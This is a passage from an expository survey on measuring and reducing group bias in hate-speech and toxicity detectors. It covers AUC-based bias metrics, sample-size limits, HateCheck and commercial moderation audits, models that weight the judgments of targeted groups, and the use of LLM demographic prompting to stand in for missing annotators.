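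Recall also changes with the threshold a website chooses. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposed three measures that need no threshold. Each is an AUC, the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, and they differ in which of the two comments mention the group. In their names, "background" comments do not mention the group, "positive" means toxic and "negative" means harmless.

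| Measure | Toxic comments | Harmless comments | Likely problem if the value is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Mention the group | Mention the group | The detector confuses abuse with harmless comments about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Background | Mention the group | False positives for the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Mention the group | Background | Missed abuse for the group |

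All three measures require a toxicity label for every comment and a record of whether it mentions the group. Subgroup AUC requires both toxic and harmless comments about the group, BPSN AUC only harmless ones, and BNSP AUC only toxic ones. A tester with very few toxic comments about a group can therefore still use BPSN AUC to check for false positives.

Suppose two harmless comments about gay people score 0.6 and 0.8, and three toxic background comments score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The toxic comment has the higher score in three of the six possible pairs, so the BPSN AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. If every toxic comment about gay people scores above 0.8, the subgroup AUC is still 1.

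Borkan and colleagues at Jigsaw found this pattern in the first version of Perspective. On simple test sentences, its subgroup AUC for "homosexual" was 0.98 and its BNSP AUC was 1.0, but its BPSN AUC was 0.43, so a toxic sentence without the word scored lower than a harmless sentence with it more often than not. In the sixth version, for which Jigsaw had added training comments to correct the bias, the BPSN AUC was 0.91.

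A detector can get a perfect result on all three measures and still fail to protect a group. Suppose attacks on Muslims score 0.65, other toxic comments score 0.9 and harmless comments score below 0.5. Every toxic comment scores above every harmless one, so all three AUCs are 1. But a website that removes comments scoring above 0.7 would miss every attack on Muslims. Borkan and colleagues proposed two more measures that detect such shifts in scores, but a website still has to check recall at its own threshold.

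### Mentioned groups and attacked groups

To test on real comments, Borkan and colleagues used Civil Comments. Crowdworkers labelled about 1.8 million of its comments for toxicity and 450,000 for the identities they mention. They chose from a list to answer questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" and similar ones about sexual orientation, religion, ethnicity and disability. People can recognise references that a search for group names would miss, such as "same-sex marriage".

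About 8% of all comments were toxic, compared with 21% of those that mentioned transgender people and 28% of those that mentioned gay people. The researchers used earlier models to find some of the comments for identity labelling, so the number of comments about each group does not measure how often people discuss that group.

A comment can mention a group without targeting it. "My Muslim neighbour is right, journalists are scum" mentions Muslims but attacks journalists. The distinction between mention and target doesn't affect a false positive rate, because a harmless comment has no target and the tester only wants to know whether mentioning Muslims leads the detector to flag it.

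Treating every toxic comment that mentions a group as an attack on that group can badly distort recall. Suppose 100 toxic comments mention Muslims but only 60 attack them, and a detector catches 30 of those 60 and 36 of the other 40. A tester who has labels only for mentions would report a recall of 66%, although recall for attacks on Muslims is 50%. To find the true figure, the tester needs labels showing whom each toxic comment attacks.

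Target labels do not fix mistakes in the toxicity labels. Borkan and colleagues state that their measures assume these are reliable.

### How many toxic comments a test needs

Even with perfect labels, a recall figure based on a few comments is imprecise. If a detector catches a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen toxic comments, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

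At a measured recall of 80%, the margin of error with 25 toxic comments is about 16 percentage points, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 96%. Reducing the margin to about 4 points takes 400 toxic comments, 16 times as many.

If 8% of comments about a group are toxic, which is the overall rate in Civil Comments, a tester has to label about 5,000 comments to find 400 toxic ones. Civil Comments is large enough to measure recall for some small groups. It has 2,499 comments that mention transgender people, and about 530 of them are toxic, so the margin of error at 80% recall is between 3 and 4 percentage points.

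Comparing groups adds uncertainty. With 25 toxic comments about each of two groups, the margin of error for the difference between their recalls is about 22 points. Chance especially affects the equal opportunity gap because it compares the highest and lowest recalls. If a detector's true recall were 80% for each of eight groups, the gap measured with 25 toxic comments per group would average about 23 points. With 400 comments per group, it would still average almost 6. A large gap in a small test is therefore weak evidence that a detector treats groups differently.

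Recall estimates are much less precise for groups defined by two traits. Suppose a test set has 10,000 toxic comments, of which 500 attack Muslims and 1,000 attack women. If the two overlap only by chance, 50 comments attack both. At 80% recall, the margin of error is 3.5 points for Muslims and 2.5 for women, but 11 for comments that attack both. The tester would need 80,000 toxic comments to find 400 that attack both, which means collecting about a million comments if 8% are toxic.

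The real overlap between target groups may be larger or smaller than chance would produce. Separate labels for each trait also don't show whether a comment attacks Muslim women or insults Muslims in one sentence and women in the next. To measure how well a detector protects Muslim women, testers have to ask annotators about Muslim women specifically.

### Tests made from templates

Testers who can't find enough real comments can write their own. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a test of 3,728 short English texts, most of them made from templates. The template "I hate [IDENTITY]" produces one sentence each about women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The researchers know which group each sentence targets because they inserted it, and adding a new group takes little work.

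HateCheck is a test based on a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. It has 29 parts. Eighteen contain hateful texts, such as threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other 11 contain harmless texts that resemble hateful ones, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" or a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it.

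The first results showed large differences between groups. A BERT model trained on a popular Twitter dataset correctly classified 35% of the template texts about women, against 69% to 74% for every other group. A second BERT model, trained on different tweets, correctly classified only 37% of the texts about disabled people. Perspective scored about 80% for all seven groups, but correctly classified only 4% of negated statements like "No Muslim deserves to die".

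Language models from 2026 do far better, but some still miss more attacks on women than on other groups. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four models in September 2026 on the 421 templates that exist for all seven groups. On the full test, every model's balanced accuracy (the average of its recall and the share of harmless texts it did not flag) was above 95%. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. The gap was 1.6 points for GLM-5.3-Flash, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed only two hateful statements about women.

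Wang and Song also asked the models to explain their answers. In 30 templates, Hy4 missed the statement about women but caught it for other groups. In 22 of these, it described the statement about women as personal dislike or an attack on one individual, but described an identical statement about another group as an attack on that group. The stated reasons may not be what determined the model's answers, but the answers were wrong either way. The gap between women and other groups remained even when the models were given HateCheck's own definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic.

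Using identical sentences for every group also avoids mistaking differences in the test for differences in how a detector treats the groups. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) counts 178 harmless texts about gay people in HateCheck and 106 about immigrants. The numbers differ partly because the test includes reclaimed slurs, which detectors often flag, for only some groups. When Wang and Song compared only the shared templates, most of the apparent differences in false positives between groups disappeared.

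HateCheck has 357 to 373 hateful texts per group, enough to estimate a recall of 80% to within about 4 points. But that margin applies only to sentences like those in HateCheck, which are not a random sample of what people post. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result rules out a particular weakness but doesn't prove that a detector works well in general. The texts have also been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on them.

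HateCheck also leaves out the comments that ingroup and outgroup annotators are most likely to judge differently. Röttger and colleagues excluded humour because people disagree about when it is hateful, and dropped any text on which fewer than four of five annotators agreed with the intended label. The councillor comment would not have qualified. The test also has no conversations, no new slang and few stereotypes specific to one group.

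It also does not cover groups defined by two traits, though an interviewee told the researchers, "As a black woman, I receive abuse that is racialised and gendered." Templates could partly fill this gap, since a tester can insert "Black women" as easily as "women". However, the resulting sentences would contain none of the insults that people use only against Black women.

Evidence from less explicit abuse suggests that these omissions matter. *SoftHateBench* (2026) tests moderation models on hostility rewritten as reasoned argument that stays within a platform's rules. Models that did well on the explicit versions did much worse on the rewritten ones, and the drop varied by target. BERT-type detectors often scored zero. GPT5-mini was the most consistent language model, but it scored 84.7 on posts about gay and lesbian people and 69.4 to 78.3 on posts about women and men. Borkan and colleagues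 likewise found lower scores and more variation between groups on real comments than on template sentences.

### How often anyone checks

Most research on hate speech detection does not fully check for unequal treatment. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 peer-reviewed studies published between 2017 and 2025. Only 20 of them (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to do so as earlier ones.

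The share that reported recall for each target group may be even lower, because an analysis of bias can concern something else, such as the dialect of a comment's author. More than a third of abuse datasets name no target group, so some researchers could not have calculated recall for each group without relabelling the comments.

### Audits of commercial moderation services

Outsiders can test a commercial detector if its owner lets them submit comments. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to Perspective and to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI between March and August 2024. They used four existing datasets with labelled targets and reported results for eight groups.

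The table shows the groups for which each service did best and worst on ToxiGen, the collection of machine-written statements. The scores are "pinned" AUCs, calculated on a test set in which half the comments are about the group and half come from the whole dataset. Borkan and colleagues criticised this measure as unreliable when some groups have a larger share of toxic comments than others. Hartmann and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments for every group.

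| Service | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.93 (disabled people) | 0.82 (women) |
| Perspective | 0.90 (women) | 0.72 (Latino people) |
| Amazon | 0.86 (women) | 0.68 (Black people) |
| Google | 0.76 (women) | 0.41 (disabled people) |
| Microsoft | 0.71 (women) | 0.49 (LGBTQ+ people) |

Each service performed worst on a different group, so a website can't assume that a problem with one detector will also affect another. Four services had their best results on comments about women and OpenAI's had its worst, but the dataset had only 202 such comments, so small differences may be due to chance. Perspective's results were almost equal for all seven groups in HateCheck, but on ToxiGen they were 0.90 for women and 0.73 for LGBTQ+ people. Some of that difference may be because the statements about some groups were harder to classify.

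Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although only 200 of the 400 were toxic. It therefore wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Perspective instead missed 75% of the toxic statements, although its AUC for ToxiGen as a whole was 0.83, another example of poor recall despite a good AUC.

Hartmann and colleagues also read a sample of the errors on two datasets. Depending on the service, 8% to 15% of the missed abuse referred to its target in an unusual way that the detector did not recognise. The researchers did not consider 7% to 12% of the supposed misses hateful, despite the dataset's label, so the published error rates are somewhat too high.

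All these tests date from 2024, so they are poor evidence of how the services perform now. They also exclude the internal systems of large social media companies. Hartmann and colleagues note that the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from very large platforms, but that this right did not cover a separate supplier such as Jigsaw.

In another test, the researchers replaced minority terms with majority ones, such as "gay" with "straight", and compared the scores. On average, LGBTQ+ terms raised the score in every service, but the increase varied widely within the category. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.24 for gay people and 0.05 for LGBTQ+ people as a whole. The researchers could not have found this difference with a dataset that records only "LGBTQ+" as the target.

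The researchers could not reach a reliable conclusion about disabled people because their template sentences did not mention disability, and they found only 31 usable sentences about it in the real posts.

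## Models that predict how each group would judge a comment

Developers can use labels linked to annotators' identities and to target groups to train a model, as well as to test one. The model can predict how different people would judge a new comment, and the developers can then choose whose predicted judgment decides whether the comment stays up. With an ordinary detector, developers make that choice before training, often without thinking about it, when they label each comment by the annotators' majority vote.

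### One output for each annotator

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes a model with a separate output for each annotator. The language model BERT turns a post into a list of numbers. Each annotator has a small set of layers, called a head, that learns to predict that person's labels from those numbers. All the heads share BERT, so each head also benefits from posts that its annotator never labelled.

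The researchers tested the design on the Gab posts and their 18 trained annotators. A vote among the 18 predicted labels matched the annotators' real majority with an F1 score of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained directly on majority labels. The improvement came from fewer false alarms, as precision (the share of flags that were correct) rose from 50% to 59%, while recall fell from 69% to 60%. The design keeps dissenting annotators' views during training, but the final majority vote still overrides them.

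The model's more useful output is a measure of disagreement among its heads. If a share *p* of the heads predict "hateful", the variance of their predictions is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 when they all agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. The variance averaged 0.049 when the model's final label was right and 0.170 when it was wrong. A platform could therefore send posts with divided predictions to a human moderator.

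The Gab annotators had labelled about 4,800 posts each. Crowdworkers usually label far fewer, so each annotator's head has little to learn from. When Zhang and Çöltekin tried the design on hate speech labels from more than 2,000 annotators, its F1 score was 0.61, compared with 0.73 for their own model. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reduces the number of heads by grouping annotators who tend to agree, and reports better results than using majority labels or one model per annotator. Developers can form these groups without demographic information, but then they can't tell which group, if any, reflects the views of Muslims.

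### A chosen jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose which annotators' predicted ratings count. Much as a film recommender predicts how each customer would rate a film, the system predicts how toxic each annotator would rate a comment, from 0 to 4. It bases the prediction on what it has learned about the comment, the annotator and the groups the annotator belongs to.

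The developer then describes a jury, for example six women and six men, half of them Black. The system draws 12 matching annotators from the dataset, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats the draw 100 times with different annotators and reports the median jury's verdict, along with how often other juries disagreed. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

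On Kumar's data, an ordinary detector's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 points on average, and the jury system's by 0.61. A version of the jury system that used annotators' groups but not their individual identities had an error of 0.81, so group membership accounted for about a third of the improvement. The ordinary detector was much worse at predicting Black annotators' ratings (an error of 1.12) than Asian annotators' (0.83). The jury system's errors were nearly equal, at 0.65 for Black annotators and 0.62 for Asian annotators.

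Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators of online communities to design juries. Most moderators wanted diversity, and ten gave priority to the groups that the sample comments attacked. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-white jurors and 31.5 times its share of non-binary jurors. They changed about 14% of the detector's decisions, but the researchers did not compare the changed decisions with the verdicts of real juries, so it is unclear whether the new decisions were better.

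Jury learning did less well in a later comparison, *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025). It was often the second-best method across five datasets but did much worse on Kumar's. Annotator overlap between the training and test data was only 40% there, so the method may have depended on training data from the same individuals. The researchers' own model, which sends each case through parts of the network that specialise in different demographic groups, did best for every group on Kumar's data. It did worse than a fine-tuned language model at predicting judgments of chatbot safety, where demographics predicted little.

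### Predicting the target group's ratings

To seat members of the target group on a jury, one must first know which group the comment attacks. Gordon and colleagues give the example of a rule that adds six women to the jury whenever a tweet contains "#metoo". A keyword rule like this would miss a comment such as "another one of them on the council", which does not name the group it attacks.

*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) combines two models. The first, trained on comments with labelled targets, identifies the group or groups a new comment could harm. The second predicts each annotator's rating from the comment and a written description of the annotator's demographics, internet use and opinions about toxic content. The system then keeps only the predictions for annotators who belong to the identified groups. If these differ from the majority's view, a platform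 can treat the majority label as suspect or send the comment to a moderator.

With the descriptions, the error in predicting the target group's average rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59. The earlier step, in which the first model identifies the target groups, is less reliable. On 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand, it named exactly the right groups for 58% and at least partly the right ones for 81%. For the other 19%, the system would predict the ratings of the wrong groups.

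Some of the improvement in predicting ratings may also come from descriptions that identify individual annotators. Fewer than 9% of the distinct descriptions fitted more than one annotator, and the researchers held back only about 5% of the comments for the test, so most of the annotators in the test had probably appeared in training. The error for individual ratings was 0.88 both with no information about the annotator and with race alone, but fell to 0.69 with the full description. The error was above 1.24 for transgender annotators.

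### Adding the annotator's group to the target's

In November 2026 Gupta and colleagues proposed a model that represents both the annotator's group and the target group but needs no information about individuals. Suppose a Black annotator has labelled a comment about Asian people. The model predicts the label in four steps:

1. A language model turns the comment *x* into a list of numbers, *h*(*x*).
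2. The model adds two learned lists of the same length, *u* for the annotator's group *a* (Black) and *v* for the target group *t* (Asian): *z* = *h*(*x*) + *u*(*a*) + *v*(*t*).
3. Two heads, one for Black annotators and one for Asian targets, each take *z* and produce a score for "toxic" and a score for "harmless". The model adds the two heads' scores together.
4. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the totals into a probability. If "toxic" leads "harmless" by 1.4, the probability that a Black annotator would call the comment toxic is 1/(1 + *e*^−1.4), or 80%.

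During training, a Black annotator's label on a comment about Asian people changes only the parts of the model for Black annotators and Asian targets, plus the layers that all groups share. The parts for Asian targets are therefore trained on every annotator's judgments of comments about Asian people, including 5,501 by white annotators and 551 by Latino annotators.

A model with a separate output head for each combination of annotator group and target group needs |A| × |T| heads, where |A| and |T| are the numbers of annotator and target groups. That is 16 heads with four groups of each kind and 400 with 20 of each, and many of the 400 would have almost no labels to learn from. A model that instead adds one effect for the annotator group and another for the target group needs |A| + |T| heads, which is 8 with four groups of each kind and 40 with 20.

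The sum can still capture some of the relationship between the two groups. The head for white annotators receives *z*, which includes the target's list, so it can respond differently to comments about Asian people and about white people. Because there were only four groups, the model had just 18% fewer trainable parameters than the paired version Gupta and colleagues compared it with. It also took about a fifth longer to train.

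### One comment under different weights

Gupta and colleagues combine the separate predictions for each annotator group using a weight, π(*a*,*t*), for how much group *a*'s view counts when the target is group *t*. For each target, the weights add up to 1. The model multiplies each group's predicted probability by its weight, adds the results and labels the comment toxic if the total is above 50%.

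Suppose that for one comment about Asian people the predicted probabilities of "toxic" are 80% for Asian annotators, 50% for Black, 40% for Latino and 20% for white annotators. Under equal weights the total is:

0.25 × 80% + 0.25 × 50% + 0.25 × 40% + 0.25 × 20% = 47.5%

The comment stays up, but if Asian annotators have a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the total is 67% and the comment comes down. The table adds two more sets of weights, including one that matches each group's share of the labels in Gupta's version of Measuring Hate Speech.

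| Weights | Asian | Black | Latino | White | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labels | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 29% | Harmless |
| Equal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 47.5% | Harmless |
| Target group favoured | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 67% | Toxic |
| Target group only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% | Toxic |

If the other three groups split the remaining weight equally, the verdict changes once the Asian annotators' weight passes 0.31. A platform can change the weights without retraining the model, so it can check which comments a new policy would affect before adopting it.

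### Results on Measuring Hate Speech

Gupta and colleagues compared their model with two others. One adds the annotator's group to the comment as extra words, as Fleisig's system does, but leaves out the survey answers. The other has a head for each target group and uses no information about the annotators. Macro-F1 here is the unweighted average across the four ethnic groups, and "gap" means the equal opportunity gap in recall.

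| Model | Macro-F1 | Gap | Macro-F1, inferred targets | Gap, inferred targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator and target groups added | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Annotator's group as extra words | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Target group only | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The last two columns are closer to real use, where a new comment has no target label and another model has to infer it. All three models are less accurate in these columns, but their ranking stays the same.

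The gap narrowed because recall rose most for the groups where it had been lowest. Recall was 32% for posts about Asian people with the model that ignores annotators and 53% with the best model. It rose from 36% to 55% for posts about Latino people, from 40% to 57% for white people and from 61% to 70% for Black people. The best model still missed 47% of the hateful posts about Asian people.

All these tests gave the target group a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, so they measure how well the model predicts ingroup labels but don't test mixed weights like those in the example. There are also few ingroup labels. The test set contained a fifth of the posts, and therefore only about 124 of the 621 judgments by Asian annotators on comments about Asian people. With so few judgments, the margin of error on a recall of 53% is at least 9 percentage points. The model's lead in F1 is fairly convincing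 because it also appeared with a different language model and on Kumar's data. The difference between gaps of 0.17 and 0.23 is much less convincing.

Only four ethnic groups had enough data, and the study did not cover religion, disability or sexual orientation, so nobody could use this version for the councillor comment. *ModelCitizens* is better suited to such a model because half its labels come from ingroup annotators. But Suvarna and colleagues kept only eight of ToxiGen's 13 target groups, partly because the recruitment site had enough annotators from those eight.

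Zhang and Çöltekin's model, from April 2026, uses more of each annotator's traits. Training moves the representations of two annotators' demographic profiles closer together when they agree about a comment and further apart when they disagree. Without this step, the F1 score on hate speech fell from 0.725 to 0.681. But the model has no separate representation of the target group, so it has to learn when a trait matters from the text alone.

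Zhang and Çöltekin's 0.725 is not comparable with Gupta's 0.65, because they drew their test labels from annotators in general and counted any score above zero as hateful. They also warn against treating their good results for minorities as evidence of fairness, since only 64 of the hate speech test labels came from non-binary annotators. They would prefer a dataset in which all annotators label the same comments, including disputed ones.

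### Predicting a group instead of a person

These successes seem to conflict with the evidence that demographics are weak predictors of how an individual will label a comment. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, offer an explanation. They divide each judgment into what people in general would say, a shift associated with the annotator's demographics, and a remainder specific to the individual. That remainder is large. In three datasets, no single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels for the same text, and pairs of annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than pairs from different groups.

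Averaging ratings from people in the same group shrinks the personal remainder but not the group's shift. If the remainder has variance σ² for one person, its average over *n* people has variance σ²/*n*, so with ten annotators the variance is a tenth as large. A model can therefore predict individual Muslim annotators' ratings poorly and still estimate fairly well how many Muslims would object.

The experiments support this only in part. Giving fine-tuned language models the annotators' demographics reduced the squared error of their estimates for groups by about 10%. But when the researchers converted the estimates into yes-or-no classifications, the F1 score for groups was 0.375 with or without demographics. A better estimate of the share who object changes a classification only if it falls on the other side of the threshold. The datasets also don't separate out texts about the annotators'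 own groups, where demographics should matter most.

### Who should set the weights

Gordon and colleagues argue that whoever builds the detector must take responsibility for choosing the jury. They acknowledge that a builder could fill it with racists, by accident or on purpose. Gupta and colleagues similarly warn about weights that favour groups who already have the most influence. Both teams recommend publishing the choice and involving the people it affects in making it. Gordon and colleagues suggest a public version of their tool in which anyone can try a different jury.

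They also worry that a platform could blame an unpopular removal on its simulated jury. Publishing the jury's weights would make that harder, since critics could ask why the platform chose them. Technical research offers little help in choosing the weights. Xu and Jurgens found that researchers in this field mostly describe how well models perform for different groups, without arguing for what would be fair.

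### Whether the target group's view should come first

Fleisig and colleagues give two reasons for prioritizing the target group's views. Its members suffer most from the harm, and they probably have the most relevant experience of it. Disagreement among ingroup annotators weakens the second reason, but the first does not require them to be experts. The first reason is limited because moderation can also harm the comment's author, who may belong to the same group.

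A majority vote also gives some groups priority, so it does not avoid the argument over whose judgment should count most. In the table above, weighting by share of labels gives white annotators 76% of the weight in judging comments about Asian people. That figure only reflects who took part, and nobody has defended it as fair.

A general rule in favour of the targets' judgements also leads to odd results. The targets that Fleisig's system handled included racists and millennials. Taken literally, the rule would let racists decide whether an attack on racists is toxic. Labelled data cannot settle which groups deserve priority, so somebody has to decide and explain why, perhaps by following anti-discrimination law.

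Comments about two groups are harder still. If someone writes that Muslims are a danger to gay people, Muslim and gay annotators may both have good reason to object, or they may disagree with each other, and some annotators are both Muslim and gay. Fleisig's system pools the members of all the groups a comment targets, which could let the larger group outvote the smaller one. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may work poorly on comments that set groups against each other.

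Giving priority to the targeted group's judgments does not necessarily mean removing more comments. In *ModelCitizens*, outgroup annotators over-flagged some groups' posts. For those groups, following the ingroup's judgment would often restore harmless comments.

Despite these problems, there is a good case for giving priority to the targeted group's predicted judgment when that group is a small minority whose members would otherwise have almost no votes. Using the predictions to choose comments for human review is safer than letting them decide removals, because a wrong prediction then wastes a moderator's time. A large site could not review every disputed comment, though, so it would have to select those with the widest predicted gaps between groups.

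### When a group disagrees within itself

Giving all the weight to Muslims' judgments does not resolve disagreement among Muslims. If 55% of them find a comment toxic, the model would label it toxic even though the other 45% disagree.

Gupta and colleagues trained a model on each group member's own label instead of one combined label per group. This may have improved the predictions slightly, but Macro-F1 rose only from 0.64 to 0.65, and the equal opportunity gap stayed the same. The model still gives each comment a single label, which can't reflect the views of people who disagree with it.

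A platform can at least find out that the group is divided. Fleisig's system predicts how much the target group's ratings vary, and its error on this measure was 28% lower than a model without information about annotators. Jury learning shows the division by drawing many juries. If a group splits 55 to 45 in favor of "toxic", about 53% of its 12-person juries will have a majority for "toxic", 26% a majority for "harmless", and 21% will tie. Those figures show a moderator that the verdict depends heavily on who is drawn.

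Some of the disagreement within a group may come from annotators answering carelessly or changing their minds. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Asking some annotators to judge the same comment twice would help a developer tell whether a community is divided or individual annotators are unsure.

Fleisig and colleagues see their predictions as a way to help collect labels from minorities, not as a replacement for collecting them. If the model predicts that a community is split over a comment, or disagrees with the majority about it, the developer knows to show that comment to more members of the community.

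## Substitutes for missing annotators

A dataset builder who has no annotators known to be Muslim has cheaper options than recruiting them. The builder can ask a language model to answer as a Muslim would, ask other people to guess what Muslims think, or infer from names and writing style which existing annotators or users are Muslim. Strong language models can estimate fairly well what share of a large group would object to a comment. They are much less reliable for small minorities, whose missing labels are the main reason for using a substitute.

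### Demographic prompting

Demographic prompting needs no training data. The builder writes a short profile of a person, adds the comment and a rating scale, and asks the model how that person would rate the comment. For the councillor comment, the prompt might ask how a Muslim woman aged 35 to 44 would rate its toxicity, from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The builder records the model's answer as the woman's label and repeats the process with other profiles.

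*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested how much a profile should include, using five datasets and five small open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. For toxicity, it tested profiles with all 255 combinations of eight traits from Kumar's data. The table shows the models' agreement with the real annotators, measured by a kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

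| Model | No profile | Best profile | All eight traits | Traits in the best profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.276 | 0.323 | 0.271 | LGBTQ status, politics |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.275 | 0.299 | 0.258 | LGBTQ status, race |
| Gemma 3 | 0.230 | 0.271 | 0.231 | Importance of religion |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.157 | 0.294 | 0.240 | Age, LGBTQ status, importance of religion |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.100 | None better | 0.072 | – |

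Four of the five models did best with one to three traits. With all eight, three of those four fell back to roughly their scores without a profile, and Qwen kept more than half of its gain. Only DeepSeek scored significantly worse with all eight traits than without a profile. The peak at one to three traits is partly an effect of the method, because there are 56 possible profiles with three traits and only one with eight, which gave the three-trait profiles many more chances to produce a high score by luck.

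Toxicity was also the task on which profiles helped most. When the same models rated how offensive Reddit comments were, profiles improved only Qwen's and Mistral's ratings, and race was the only trait that helped. Developers cannot easily tell in advance which traits to include in a profile. Kamruzzaman and colleagues found no significant relationship between how strongly a trait influenced people's ratings and how much it helped a model, although some of these comparisons covered only five traits.

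### Whose view a model gives

Models also agree with some demographic groups more than others when the prompt contains no profile. Brown and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label texts from four datasets, and compared the 75,223 labels with those of individual annotators. The models were at most about 5% more likely to agree with one demographic group than another. They agreed more with white annotators on POPQUORN and with non-white annotators on NLPositionality. Disagreement among annotators about a text predicted the models' agreement with them far better than demographics did.

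Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern. Their data cannot support this conclusion for any one minority, because they merged all ethnic groups except white people into a single category. In NLPositionality, 766 of the 1,062 annotators who gave their race fell into that category, making it the majority.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, kept Black and Asian annotators separate. They tested 23 open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. They recorded the probability a model gave to each of the five ratings, rather than a single answer, and compared it with the spread of ratings from real members of the group. Their similarity score is 1 if the two match exactly and 0 if they are at opposite ends of the scale.

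One Reddit comment complained about men who tell women what to do with their bodies. Of the four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. Llama 70B, answering as a woman, assigned a probability of 84% to "not offensive at all" and only 1% to the top two ratings combined. Its similarity score was 0.67.

Four women are too few to prove anything, but the example illustrates Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson's (2025) warning that language models flatten identity groups by presenting their members as more alike than they are. Brown and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found the same for political opinions, which varied less among simulated people than in the real population. Flattening matters for moderation because it hides disagreement within a group. If 55% of Muslims object to a comment, five simulated Muslims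 may all object, and the builder will think Muslims agree about it.

Profiles can also make a model's ratings less like those of the group they describe. Without a profile, most of the instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests, as chatbots are) rated offensiveness more like white annotators than like Black or Asian ones. When Occhipinti and colleagues told these models to rate as a Black annotator would, the models' similarity to real Black annotators fell by 0.074, equivalent to moving 30% of a model's probability one step further from those annotators' ratings. The drop was about half as large for Asian annotators and for women.

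The models exaggerated how much the groups differ. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, but the Black profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Larger models did not benefit more from profiles than smaller ones. Models without instruction tuning improved for every group, but mainly because their original ratings were too high and the profiles happened to lower them.

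Similar problems appear in hate speech data. *From Self to Other* (Piot and Parapar, 2026) compared pairs of groups in the Measuring Hate Speech dataset. The majority verdicts of real Christians and real atheists agreed with a kappa of 0.645. Llama 3.1 8B's simulated Christians and atheists agreed no better than chance. Those simulated by Nemo 12B, another open model, agreed about as much as the real ones (0.673), but may have disagreed over different comments. Nemo's simulated liberals and conservatives agreed far less than real ones did (0.328 against 0.812), although that test had only 96 comments. Giorgi and colleagues had already found little resemblance between simulated and human biases in the same dataset.

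### Asking outsiders to guess

In perspective-taking, annotators answer a question about other people, such as "What percentage of women would call this toxic?", instead of "Is this toxic?" Anyone can answer it, so dataset builders don't need annotators from the group in question. In *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2025) checked such guesses against a large set of real opinions.

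One study used 120 comments, half attacking women and half attacking men. At least 50 women and 50 men said whether they found each comment toxic, and the share of each sex who did became the correct answer for that sex. Another 258 people then guessed those shares.

Duan and colleagues scored the guesses by mean squared error, the average squared distance from the correct share. Direct labels from group members are unbiased, but the estimate is imprecise when there are only a few of them. If a share *f* of women find a comment toxic, the expected squared error from asking *n* women is *f*(1 − *f*)/*n*. For a comment that 60% find toxic, that is 0.24 with one woman and 0.024 with ten. Guesses vary less from person to person, but people tend to guess too low for toxic comments and too high for harmless ones. Averaging more guesses does not remove that bias.

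When an outsider's guess cost the same as a direct label, direct labels were more accurate at every budget. Guesses did better only when a direct label cost ten times as much and the budget covered no more than one per comment. Outsiders were less biased when they had to estimate the views of both sexes at once. With a limited budget, the best estimates came from combining many outsiders' guesses with one to three direct labels, using a statistical model to correct the outsiders' bias.

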